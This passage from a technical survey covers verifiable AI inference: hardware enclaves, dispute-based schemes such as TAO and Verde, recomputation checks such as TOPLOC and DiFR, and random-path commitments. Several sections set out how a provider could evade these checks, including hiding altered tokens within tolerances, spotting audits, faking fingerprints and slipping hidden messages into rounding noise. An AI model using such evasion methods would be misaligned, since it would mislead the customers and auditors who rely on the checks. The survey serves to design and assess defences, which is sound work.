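Large technology companies have adopted private inference mainly to assure users that nobody else will read their prompts. Apple's Private Cloud Compute has served iPhones and Macs since 2024. Meta uses AMD's and NVIDIA's protections for WhatsApp. Google described its Private AI Compute in November 2025. It uses AMD's protection for the servers that receive requests and Google's own platform for the AI chips that run the model.

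Google's technical brief also shows how a privacy system can fail to prove which model ran. A machine receives its credentials only after its attestation matches "internal reference values", as noze quotes the brief, so Google is checking its machines against its own list. This protects users if one machine has been tampered with, but an outsider can't tell from a match which model is on the machine.

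The two leading American AI developers are at an earlier stage. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. Anthropic published a design with the security firm Pattern Labs in June 2025 and called it "just a sketch of our research". If either company offered such a service for its main models, private inference's share could grow quickly, because buyers would no longer have to give up those models to get it.

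To prove which model ran, customers would also need access to the serving code. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has come closest to promising this. It added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September, and *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that it plans to publish the full serving software. Cohere says it wants to let independent auditors confirm that the software does not log, export or leak data. The auditors could also check how the server identifies the weights it loads.

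## TAO and Verde, systems that accept an answer unless someone disputes it

Optimistic verification relies on a deposit instead of special hardware. The provider runs the model on ordinary machines and loses its deposit if a challenger shows that an answer is wrong. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea from blockchains, where similar systems settle disputes over batches of transactions.

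### How a dispute narrows to one operation

A request goes through up to four steps:

1. The provider runs the model and posts a commitment to the model, the prompt and the answer, backed by the deposit.
2. A challenger, who has also put down a deposit, runs the same model on the same prompt. If nobody objects within the dispute window, the answer becomes final.
3. If the challenger objects, the two sides compare intermediate results until they find the first operation on which they disagree.
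4. A referee carries out that one operation and takes the deposit of the side that got it wrong.

The referee can be a very weak computer, such as a program on a blockchain. The two sides start from the same input but get different outputs, so their calculations must first differ at some operation. They agree on everything before it, so the referee only has to check that operation.

The two sides find the disputed operation by bisection. Suppose a run has a million operations and the provider cheated at operation 700,000. Both sides first reveal a hash of their results after 500,000 operations. The hashes match, so the error is in the second half. The hashes after 750,000 operations differ, so the error is between operations 500,001 and 750,000. The hashes after 625,000 match, which narrows the range again. Each round halves the range, and 2^20 is slightly more than a million, so 20 rounds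 leave a single operation. A billion operations would take 30 rounds.

The provider gains nothing by lying during the search. A false hash at a midpoint only changes which operation the search ends on. The disputed range always begins with a result both sides accept and ends with one they disagree on, so a cheating provider must eventually defend a wrong result for a single operation. A side that stops responding loses by default.

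Comparing hashes only works if two honest runs produce identical bits, which floating-point arithmetic on different GPUs does not guarantee. Conway and colleagues used fixed-point numbers and software routines that give the same results on every machine. As with FlashProve, the provider would then have to serve a different version of its usual model. TAO accepts small differences between honest runs, while Verde eliminates them.

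### TAO sets a tolerance for each operator

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) splits a model into its operators, such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax. The tested models have between 1,000 and 5,000 operators. TAO gives each operator two tolerances for how far honest results may differ.

One bound comes from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. In FP32, the 32-bit format that Yao and colleagues used, each addition can be off by at most one part in 2^24 (about 17 million). The worst-case error for a sum of 4,096 terms is about 4,096 times that, or 0.02% of the sum of the terms' absolute values. Rounding errors partly cancel, so a probabilistic version of the bound grows only with the square root of the number of terms. For the same sum, it is about 0.0015% and holds with at least 99.93% probability if the errors are independent.

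To set the other tolerance, Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, recorded how much each operator's results differed, and multiplied the largest differences by three. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

In a dispute, the provider divides the model into slices, and the challenger reruns them and picks the first one whose output differs from the provider's by more than the measured tolerance. They repeat this on the chosen slice until one operator remains. If the provider's result for that operator falls outside the theoretical bound, a mechanical check settles the case. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operator and votes, using the measured tolerance. Fraud small enough to stay within the theoretical bound therefore goes to the committee, most of whose members must be honest. This is a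 stronger assumption than the usual one for optimistic systems, which is that at least one challenger is honest.

TAO slowed Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by only 0.3%. This figure measures the effect of turning on repeatable settings in the GPU software, and it seems to compare two runs in FP32, which uses 32 bits per weight. Commercial services mostly use 8 bits or fewer. If such a service had to switch to FP32, it would need at least four times as much memory for the weights and would read at least four times as much weight data per decode step, which would matter far more than the 0.3% slowdown. Yao and colleagues say TAO can handle lower precision if the provider declares it and measures new tolerances, but they did not test this.

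A dispute takes the challenger between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one forward pass. This is close to one pass because the halving means rerunning half the model, then a quarter, then an eighth, which adds up to almost the whole model. The range is wide because some operators take much more work than others. The challenger has also already done the run that revealed the discrepancy. For a long reply, the two sides first have to find the token where they diverged.

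Yao and colleagues used Ethereum's Holesky test network as the coordinator that holds deposits and enforces deadlines. Posting a commitment took about 226,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, and a dispute took about 2 million. If each unit of gas cost a billionth of an ether and an ether cost $3,000, the commitment would cost 68 cents and the dispute $6. Computing a 1,000-token reply can cost a tenth of a cent, so a provider would need to put thousands of replies under one commitment. The provider could instead avoid the fee by using an ordinary company as coordinator, which TAO allows if everyone trusts that company.

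### Whether a cheat can hide inside the tolerance

A tolerance lets a dishonest provider alter the computation slightly without being caught. Yao and colleagues tested how much an attacker could exploit this by simulating one who knows all the tolerances and adds small errors throughout the model, tuned to make it choose a particular wrong token. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B. The last column shows how much failed attacks narrowed the gap between the scores of the right token and the wrong one, on average.

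| Tolerance | Successful attacks | Gap narrowed by |
|---|---|---|
| Largest measured differences | 0% | 0.8–0.9 |
| Three times those differences | 0% | 2.1–2.3 |
| Theoretical, probabilistic | 0.6–2.4% | 7.3–8.4 |
| Theoretical, worst case | 6.4–12.6% | 18.9–21.2 |

The zeros offer limited reassurance because the attacker had a very hard task. The wrong tokens were random choices from wide bands of the vocabulary, and the reported percentages imply that their scores started about 18 to 26 points behind the right token's. A gap of 18 points makes the right token about 66 million times as likely as the wrong one. A cheat trying only to swap the two leading candidates would often need to close a gap of less than one point. If the attacker could shift a close rival's score as far as a random token's, a tolerance that allows a shift of 2.1 points would permit the swap whenever the leader was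 less than about eight times as likely as the rival. Nobody has tested this attack, and similar words may be harder to separate because their scores tend to move together.

Yao and colleagues propose fixing a tie-break rule in advance so that the provider can't decide choices that are too close to call. They have not measured how well the rule works.

Swapping close candidates could help someone steer an answer, but it saves no computing time. A provider trying to save money would use a smaller or more heavily quantized model, which would produce much larger errors. Rounding a weight to a common 8-bit floating-point format can change it by about 6%, whereas the measured differences for Qwen3-8B were mostly around a hundred-thousandth or less. TAO should catch this kind of fraud easily as long as the declared model runs in FP32. If the declared model used 8 bits, TAO would probably need wider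 tolerances, and a slightly cheaper copy would be harder to detect.

### Verde makes honest runs identical

In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the client sends the same job to at least two providers and accepts the results if they match. If they differ, the providers reveal hashes of their intermediate results, and a referee finds the first operator on which they disagree. Often the referee doesn't need to compute anything, because the hashes show that one provider used the wrong weights or left out part of the model. Otherwise it reruns only that operator, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

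The client gets the right answer if at least one provider is honest. If all of them are dishonest and return the same false result, no dispute begins. Arun and colleagues point out that two providers that rent machines in the same data centre could also suffer the same fault.

Identical hashes require identical arithmetic. Arun and colleagues achieve this with a library called RepOps. In a matrix multiplication, a GPU can compute many entries of the result at once without changing their values. RepOps keeps this parallelism but adds up the terms within each entry in a fixed order. The fixed order leaves parts of the GPU idle. On an A100, inference took 58% longer for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 98% longer for one with 8 billion.

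Two providers running the larger model this way would use nearly four times the GPU time of one ordinary run, so the overhead ratio r is about 3, which fails the opt-in test. Checking only a sample of requests would not solve the problem, because the provider would still have to use the slower arithmetic for every request.

The overhead may be much smaller with more recent software. In vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026), kernels (GPU routines) that produce bit-identical results in training and inference added 25% overhead to a reinforcement-learning run on eight H100s. That is an easier goal than Verde's, which requires identical results across different types of GPU, and the 25% overhead would still exceed the 10% limit for default use.

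Verde's developer, Gensyn, now uses the reproducible arithmetic but apparently not the dispute protocol. dcolley's survey lists Verde as running on Gensyn's main network since April 2026, but Gensyn names a different product, the Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), as the network's verification layer. Ortega, Decker and Boneville's *Introducing REE* explains that each run produces a receipt with the model, prompt, settings and output, which a checker verifies by rerunning the whole job. According to Binance's *Gensyn's Vision*, the product that launched in April was Delphi, a prediction market. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* reports that an AI model with fixed weights decides who wins each bet, and that anyone can use REE to rerun the decision.

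REE has overcome some of the original library's limits. Arun and colleagues could guarantee identical results only on single GPUs, while Gensyn's documentation covers models of up to 72 billion parameters spread over several GPUs. In April, Gensyn reported cutting the overhead of reproducibility to a third of its previous level but gave no absolute figure. Exact agreement still depends on the software version. Version 0.8.0 changed some results for contexts longer than 256 tokens, so a checker may need an older version of REE to verify an older receipt.

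### Deposits deter cheating, but somebody has to pay for the checks

Let g be the money a provider saves with one false answer, q the chance that somebody catches it, and D the deposit. On average, a provider gives 1/q false answers before getting caught, which saves it g/q. Cheating therefore loses money if

q · D > g.

If a false answer saves the provider a tenth of a cent and one in a thousand false answers gets caught, a deposit of just over $1 is enough to make cheating unprofitable. If the answer settles a $1 million bet, the same detection rate requires a deposit of about $1 billion. Deposits therefore work well against providers who cut costs across many requests, but poorly against someone who wants to falsify a single valuable answer.

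The chance q depends on challengers, who earn nothing if the deterrent works. Let C be the cost of rerunning a request and R the reward for exposing a false answer. If a fraction c of answers is false, a challenger earns c·R − C per check on average. With C at a tenth of a cent and R at $1, checking covers its cost only if at least one answer in a thousand is false. If the deposit deters all cheating, challengers lose a tenth of a cent on every check and eventually stop. The provider can then cheat safely.

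Conway and colleagues analyse this "verifier's dilemma" as a game. In equilibrium, the provider cheats with probability

C / (R + L),

where L is the challenger's loss from a fraud that nobody exposes. A larger reward lowers the rate of cheating but never brings it to zero.

The dilemma also weakens the claim that one honest party is enough. Conway and colleagues calculate that a system with ten validators, each with a 50% chance of being malicious, is 99.9% secure. The calculation assumes that every honest validator checks every answer. If all ten are honest but each checks only 1% of answers, a false answer has less than a 10% chance of being caught.

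A system whose providers are honest therefore needs a steady source of money to pay for checks that find nothing. Forfeited deposits can't supply it, because honest providers don't forfeit any. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) puts the cost of opML at roughly that of ordinary inference, but this excludes payments to checkers. Paying them to rerun a fraction p of requests adds an extra cost of p·r, as with any other form of sampling, and r is about 1 if a check repeats the whole run.

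Yao and colleagues accept this and fund random audits from users' fees. Voluntary challengers can add checks at their own risk. Auditing 5% of requests adds 5% to the bill if one auditor reruns each selected request, or 15% if three do. A larger deposit would deter the same cheating with fewer audits, but it would also make each false alarm more expensive. TAO raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, but the true rate could still be 0.3%. If one request in a thousand were audited with a $1,000 deposit at stake, false alarms at that rate would cost an honest provider an average of 0.3 cents per request, three times the cost of the inference in the example.

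Conway and colleagues propose an "attention challenge" instead. The provider first publishes only a hash of the answer. Each validator hashes its own address together with the answer it computed, and must respond if the result falls below a threshold. A validator who skipped the computation can't tell whether it has to respond, and pays a penalty if it wrongly stays silent. Checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of having to respond, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the cost of a rerun.

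The scheme is estimated to cost "only" $0.002 per request, but the inference in the example costs $0.001. One validator's rerun adds another $0.001, bringing r to 3. Every validator must repeat every request, and honest runs must give identical answers.

Verde's clients avoid the dilemma by paying for a second run of every job. Arun and colleagues leave open how to reward providers for taking part in disputes.

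All these remedies require re-execution in some form, so a client who trusts the auditor could accept the auditor's verdict. Bisection is useful when the auditor and the provider accuse each other and no neutral party has the resources to run the model.

### What stands in the way at a frontier lab

Challengers need the model's weights, so the owner of a closed model would have to choose who can dispute its answers. Yao and colleagues suggest that a regulated or contract-bound intermediary could rerun the model while keeping it confidential. A lab might admit only one or two such auditors, and the system's security would then depend on them rather than on anyone who wanted to raise a dispute. The auditors would also need hardware comparable to the provider's.

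Frontier models also differ from those in the tests. The largest language model TAO tested has 8 billion parameters and is not a mixture-of-experts model. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert, and two honest runs may then differ by far more than rounding error. The proposed tie-break rule would have to work for the choice of expert as well. A new type of GPU or a software update can also push honest results outside the measured tolerances, so a provider that changes its systems often would have to keep remeasuring them.

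The usual seven-day dispute window comes from blockchain practice, and the computation needs much less time. Yao and colleagues needed 13 rounds for a dispute over Qwen3-8B. If each side had ten minutes to respond in each round, a dispute would last at most about four hours. Malicious challengers could prolong the wait by disputing a correct answer one after another, although each would lose a deposit. Nine such disputes in a row would take up to about 39 hours.

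Even a challenge window of a few hours is too long for an AI agent that acts on an answer immediately. If the agent deleted a database or sent a payment because of a wrong answer, a successful challenge hours later would cost the provider its deposit but would not undo the action.

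## TOPLOC and DiFR, checking an answer by running the model again

A checker who has the model's weights can run a request again and compare the replies. If the second run takes as much GPU time as the first, r is 1, the limit for opt-in use. TOPLOC and DiFR, two methods from 2025, usually take less GPU time because the checker already has the reply and only needs to confirm it.

### Confirming a reply takes less work than writing it

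Like DeepProve and FlashProve, a checker can run the prompt and the finished reply through the model in one prefill pass and skip the slow decode phase. The saving depends on how long the prompt and the reply are. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, uses an average request of 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 output tokens, based on OpenRouter's traffic in late 2025. Suppose a GPU prefills 8,000 tokens a second, about the rate implied by Anthropic's baseline for Llama 4 Maverick, and decodes a quarter as fast, which is within the usual range. The original request then takes

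5,400/8,000 + 600/2,000 = 0.975 seconds,

and the check takes

6,000/8,000 = 0.75 seconds.

This gives r = 0.77. If decode is five times as slow as prefill, r is 0.71, and if it is three times as slow, r is 0.83. The saving is modest because most of the work in this request was prefill. With a 500-token prompt and a 3,000-token reply, r falls to 0.28.

Caching can push r above 1. Providers keep the results for earlier turns of a conversation so they don't have to process the same text again. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a set of replayed chats, about 64% of prompt tokens repeated the previous turn. If the provider had cached that share of the average prompt, the original request would take only 0.54 seconds, and r would be 1.4. The checker can avoid this by waiting until the conversation ends and checking all the turns in one pass.

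Recomputation therefore passes the opt-in test for most requests but fails the test for default use, because r stays between 0.2 and 0.33 even when the prompt is negligibly short. Recomputation does well when the checker tests only a sample of requests. At r = 0.77, a 10% budget covers about one request in eight, compared with one in several hundred for FlashProve.

### Why two honest runs disagree

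*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum of four numbers to show how a server's load changes the order of additions, and therefore the rounding. When a GPU handles one request, it has idle units, so it splits the sum between two of them and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When it handles four requests, each unit computes whole sums from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d.

A checker using the prefill shortcut can also get slightly different numbers from the provider's, even on the provider's own machine. Xin and colleagues explain that a GPU groups its additions differently when it prefills 100 tokens and decodes 50 than when it prefills all 150.

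*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traces how a small difference of this kind changed a reply on an H100. At step 280, one token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, another token overtook it, and the rest of the reply diverged. In Xin and colleagues' tests, changing only the load on a standard server altered its answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

Other users' requests can also affect which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses. But in two widely used inference programs, Cankaya found that the text of the other requests never changed the results, though the number of requests in a batch often did.

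Cankaya also found very little true randomness. With the same type of GPU, software, number format, division across GPUs and batch size, repeated runs matched bit for bit. The exceptions came from a few GPU routines for integer-quantized models. These routines add partial sums in whatever order they finish. Among the large models tested, only Kimi-K2-Thinking had this problem.

### Making inference repeatable

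One response is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, much as Verde's RepOps does, but this can slow the GPU considerably. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a matrix multiplication routine of this kind at 194 trillion operations a second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard one. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slow routines, and total throughput fell by 56%.

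The deterministic modes of the main serving programs were still slow in November 2026. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per output token as the standard settings, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. These slowdowns are well above the roughly 20% throughput loss reported for the first such routines in 2025. As with RepOps, checking only a sample of requests does not reduce the slowdown.

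Several prototypes avoid most of this cost:

- CoRun keeps the fast routines but always gives them batches of the same shape. It prefills each prompt alone and pads every decode step to 256 requests. One decode step took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 88.4 for the batch-invariant routines and 19.4 for ordinary serving. With few users, most of the 256 places are empty and the advantage disappears.
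- BlockLock fixes the shape only for the requests that need protection. It added 0.5 to 0.8% to the latency of standard batching in PyTorch, a general-purpose AI library.
- Detent identifies the few settings that change with the load and fixes those. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as standard serving, on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Detent is the most promising of these for verification. A second program that used the same routines and settings reproduced every token probability bit for bit in a single pass over the finished text. A checker could therefore use the prefill shortcut and still require an exact match. If GPU time rises in line with latency, Detent adds 4 to 17% to the GPU time for all traffic, which may use up the 10% budget before any checking starts.

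*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant routines for a frontier-scale model and calls their overhead minimal. DeepSeek built them mainly for debugging and for keeping training consistent with inference. Xin and colleagues found that a reinforcement-learning run collapsed with standard serving but stayed stable with Detent. Developers therefore have reasons besides verification to make inference repeatable, and doing so would also help verification.

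Cankaya proposes leaving the server unchanged and recording the conditions of each run so that the checker can recreate them. Most conditions rarely change, and the batch size adds one integer per decode step to the record. This creates almost no overhead for the provider, but the checker has to repeat decode step by step instead of using prefill, so r returns to about 1.

The checker doesn't need the same GPUs as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on ordinary CPUs, and its output matched the GPUs' bit for bit on the layers tested in a model with 4 billion parameters. Checking 3,200 average requests a day from a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about three large CPUs, or perhaps 30 with the extra work of emulation. That many checks would have a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its requests.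 The program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models.

### What TOPLOC fingerprints

The other response is to accept small differences. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a fingerprint of the model's last hidden state while the model writes the reply. The last hidden state is the list of numbers from which the model calculates its token scores. TOPLOC keeps the 128 largest values for every 32 new tokens, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones.

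TOPLOC stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which takes 258 bytes. Storing each value with its position would take 768 bytes. For an average 600-token reply, TOPLOC stores about 5 kilobytes, a few thousand times less than a FlashProve proof.

To check the reply, a validator runs the text through the model as prefill, finds its own 128 largest values and compares them with the fingerprint. It rejects the reply if more than 90 values have different exponents or if the digits of the rest differ too much. Honest runs never differed in more than 28 exponents across different GPUs and attention software.

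In the main test, each of four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters answered 2,000 prompts. TOPLOC accepted every honest reply and rejected every reply from the other three models. It also rejected every reply written under a hidden extra instruction, such as one to advertise a vitamin supplement. Even with no errors in 2,000 trials, the true error rate could still be about 0.15%, or 1,500 false alarms in a million checks.

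These models are easy to tell apart, but quantization is harder to detect. TOPLOC could distinguish 32-bit from 16-bit arithmetic, but Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds miss quantization, although a classifier trained on the same fingerprints detected 4-bit weights.

The TOPLOC preprint said validation was up to 100 times faster than generation. The conference version by Ong and colleagues says only "significantly faster", which is more sensible. A hundredfold gain is conceivable when a GPU generates one reply at a time and leaves most of its capacity idle, but a busy server has much less idle capacity, so the gain would be smaller.

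### How DiFR uses the random seed

DiFR's main version needs no fingerprint because the reply itself is the evidence. It relies on how most serving programs draw tokens. They use the seed to generate a random number for each possible token, add it to that token's score and pick the token with the highest total.

Suppose the model gives "red" a score of 5.0 and "blue" 4.2, and the seed adds 0.3 to "red" and 1.4 to "blue". The totals are 5.3 and 5.6, so the model writes "blue". A checker whose arithmetic rounds differently might get 5.31 and 5.59, which still gives "blue". If the provider had sent "red", DiFR would record a divergence of 0.28, the gap between the checker's highest total and its total for the token it received. A matching token has a divergence of zero. DiFR caps very large divergences and averages them over many tokens.

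Honest runs usually match on more than 98% of tokens, and the mismatches tend to have small gaps. One bad token is still weak evidence, because compressed copies also agree with the original most of the time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, a 4-bit copy matched 93% of tokens. Even the right model with the wrong seed matched 85%, because much of a text is so predictable that changing the seed doesn't change the token.

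The table shows how well DiFR separated honest from faulty runs of this model, the most difficult of the three tested. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The scores count only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches. The 8-bit cache stores results for earlier tokens in compressed form, and temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is.

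| Output tokens examined | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

Karvonen and colleagues' main figure for 4-bit weights, above 0.999 within 300 tokens, covers all false-positive rates. At false-positive rates below 1%, 300 tokens give 0.977, so a cautious checker should plan on closer to 1,000. Ten thousand tokens are about 17 average replies, which take roughly 13 seconds of GPU time to check at the rates above. That is little compute, but the result applies to the whole batch and does not identify which reply was false.

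A second version, Activation-DiFR, can check a single reply. Like TOPLOC, it stores a fingerprint of the model's internal values, but it compresses them with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between lists of numbers. It needed two to four tokens to detect 4-bit weights and about 16 to detect the 8-bit cache. Its fingerprints were 25 to 75% smaller than TOPLOC's for the same accuracy.

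Customers can try DiFR on open models by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the need for a shared seed. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way, with about 500,000 output tokens each. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. At least two of those three used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the gap. DiFR can show that a provider departs from a specification, but people have to determine why and whether it matters.

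Audits that look only at the output text don't need fingerprints or seeds from the provider, but how well they detect quantization varies with the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a text classifier easily recognized quantized copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but did no better than chance on those of an 8-billion-parameter one.

### Who can rerun a secret model

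For a closed model, the developer's own staff can do the rerun most easily. A separate internal team with its own copy of the weights could catch faulty software or an intruder on the serving machines without the weights leaving the company. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's report of the result.

An outside auditor gives them better evidence, but the developer has to trust the auditor with its most valuable secret. A secure facility reduces that risk. The auditor could bring its own software to a sealed room at the developer's site and leave with only a pass or fail result. Cankaya's CPU program would suit such a facility, since neither side would have to trust a GPU supplied by the other.

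A TEE can do a similar job without a room. *IMMACULATE* (2026) runs the reference model in 32-bit arithmetic inside an Intel TDX enclave and compares its scores with those of the deployed model. In *EigenAI* (2026), an enclave decrypts the request, verifies it and then erases the secrets. The checker's machine is still open to physical attack, but guarding one machine is much easier than guarding a fleet. Checking one request in 1,000 takes less than a thousandth of the provider's computing power, though the machine still has to be large enough to hold the model.

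### What the provider has to record

At the AViD workshop in May 2026, Roy Rinberg of Harvard, a co-author of DiFR, presented a recomputation prototype designed to overcome nondeterminism. Anjay Friedman of RAND led a discussion on how to log a model's inputs and outputs securely and completely so that they can be sampled later, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

A usable log has to contain the whole prompt (including any hidden instructions), the exact output tokens, the seed, the sampling settings and the model version. For exact recomputation, it also has to record the hardware, the software, how the work was divided across GPUs and the batch sizes. At four bytes per token, an average request takes up 24 kilobytes. A million requests would take up 24 gigabytes, while FlashProve proofs for the same requests would take up 19 terabytes.

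The larger problem is that providers who control their own logs can leave out the requests on which they cheated. Customers who keep a signed receipt for each reply can expose gaps in the log. Regulators receive no replies, so for them Cankaya suggests network taps, devices that monitor everything entering and leaving a server.

These logs contain private conversations, which some providers promise not to store. Such a provider could keep only a hash of each conversation and let the customer keep the text. The checker could then verify a request only if the customer handed over the conversation, and could use the hash to detect whether the customer had changed it.

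### Ways to cheat the checker

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can recognize spot checks at temperature zero and answer only those honestly. Checks on ordinary traffic avoid this problem if the provider cannot predict which replies will be checked, but they also need a seed that the provider did not choose. Otherwise, it could generate replies with several seeds and send the one it prefers, since any of them would pass.

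Fingerprints of internal values have a different weakness. A provider can write the reply with a small model, run the finished text through the large one as prefill, and save valid fingerprints. This can cost less than honest inference, contrary to what Karvonen and colleagues argue, because the large model runs only prefill and skips decode. In the example with a 3,000-token reply, it could save up to 72% of the GPU time, minus the time used by the small model. DiFR's main version should catch this, because the small model's tokens would often differ from those that the large model's scores and the seed would produce. Many providers also use small models legitimately to draft tokens that the large model then accepts or corrects. Nobody has tested DiFR on this practice, and using it there would require the provider to log which drafts the large model accepted.

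Very small changes can be mistaken for honest differences. DiFR never detected the temperature change in the table, though it needed only a few thousand tokens when the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider. It also missed a simulated bug that picked one of the top two tokens at random in 1% of cases, until Karvonen and colleagues counted only the largest gaps. An attacker who changes one close token choice in one important reply would probably escape detection. If honest runs disagree on 2% of tokens, a 600-token reply contains about 12 places where a substitution might pass as rounding. Cankaya worries that a provider could use this freedom, which exact recomputation removes, to send hidden messages.

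All these methods fail if the auditor is dishonest, because an auditor can report a "pass" without running the model. Anyone can repeat the check on an open model. If the model is closed, a regulator could split the sample among several auditors or secretly add altered records to see whether the auditor rejects them. The provider could spot the altered records by comparing them with its own log and warn the auditor, so the auditor must have no contact with the provider until it has delivered its results.

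## A cheaper cryptographic check that opens a random part of the computation

To check a run by recomputing it, the checker needs the model's weights and a machine that can run the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) describes a check that requires neither. The provider commits to every intermediate value of a run, and the client then asks to see a small random subset of those values. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of the same model. The guarantee is weaker because it rests partly on experiments.

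### One round

A neural network consists of neurons, each of which holds one number, its activation. A neuron takes the activations of the neurons that feed into it (its parents), multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function φ:

a_j = φ(Σ_i w_ij · a_i).

The trace is the list of all activations in a run. Before any round begins, the client needs a commitment to the right model's weights, from a source it trusts. A round then has four steps:

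1. The provider runs the model and sends the output together with a commitment to the trace, built as a tree of hashes.
2. The client sends a random number. It picks out one neuron in the output layer, then one of that neuron's parents, then one of that parent's parents, and so on back to the prompt.
3. For each neuron on this path, the provider opens its activation, the activations of all its parents, and the weights between them.
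4. The client checks the openings against the two commitments and recomputes each neuron on the path from its parents.

Suppose a neuron has parents with activations 2, 0.5 and 1, the weights are 3, −2 and 1, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The neuron's activation should be 6 − 1 + 1 = 6. If the provider committed to 8, the client rejects the reply.

The prompt is fixed at one end of the trace and the claimed output at the other, so a false output requires at least one neuron in between whose value does not follow from its parents. A path passes through every layer, including the late ones, where Anchuri and colleagues found that differences between models mainly show up. Checking isolated neurons would be simpler, but many of those checks would land on neurons that look right.

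### Fast next to a proof, less so next to inference

All the times below come from one desktop computer with an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU. The size of zkLLM's proof comes from Sun and colleagues.

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the evidence | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | 388.3 seconds |
| Checking it | 12.4 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |
| Data sent | About 3.4 megabytes | 183 kilobytes |

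The trace in this test had 192 arrays, each with 64 rows of 4,096 numbers, which suggests a text of 64 tokens. The length of zkLLM's text is not given, but a difference in length can hardly explain a 67,000-fold gap. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) measured 370 seconds for zkLLM on a 128-token prompt in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*.

The overhead ratio r is less favorable. An RTX 3090 reads its memory at 936 gigabytes a second, so it needs at least 14 milliseconds to read the model's 13.5 gigabytes of weights and process 64 tokens together. A commitment that takes 5.8 milliseconds could add up to 40% to that time, for an r of 0.4. If the GPU generates the 64 tokens one by one for a single user, it needs at least 0.9 seconds, and r falls below 0.01. On a busy server, r would fall between these values, so the method may or may not pass the test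 for default use.

The provider also has to store the trace until the client sends the random number. At 16 bits per number, the trace is 1.6 megabytes per token, or more than 9 gigabytes for an average request of 6,000 tokens. A provider that faces only occasional checks could avoid storing every trace by first committing to just the prompt and reply. If the checker picks that request, the provider would rerun it and commit to the trace before learning the path.

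The 3.4-megabyte figure is probably too low for long texts. It counts one row of 4,096 four-byte numbers from each of the 192 arrays, which comes to 3.1 megabytes, or 1.6 after compression. Hashes add 0.1 megabytes, and the weights double the total to 3.4. An attention step also depends on stored values from every earlier token, which a single row per array does not include.

### What one path can catch

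A single path can often catch a provider that takes shortcuts throughout the computation. If 1% of the neurons in each of 192 steps are wrong, and the path is equally likely to pass through any neuron in a step, it misses all the wrong ones with probability 0.99^192, or about 15%, so it catches the provider about 85% of the time.

The check rarely catches a single altered neuron. A path hits one false neuron in a layer of 4,096 with probability 1/4,096, so a provider could give about 12,000 false answers before the chance of detection reached 95%. Opening 100 paths would raise the chance per answer to about 2.4%, but the client would have to download some 340 megabytes. A provider that makes such a change still does nearly all the work of an honest run, so it gains control over a reply without saving money. Anchuri and colleagues leave protecting language models against such attackers as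 an open problem.

The check has a formal guarantee against a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's real trace. The chance of missing the swap is at most the probability that two models with clearly different outputs have similar traces, plus the probability that the opened path doesn't reveal a real difference between the traces. Neither probability has been proven to be small, so the guarantee depends on measurements.

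The main measurement compared the chat version of Llama 2 7B with the base version Meta trained it from. Their weights differ by only about 5%. On 25 short texts, the base model's activations failed the chat model's equations in every block, by an average of 0.013 in the first block and 0.267 in the last. Tests on image classifiers gave similar results. Even two cat-and-dog classifiers whose training differed only in the dog photos were at least 0.081 apart on every path.

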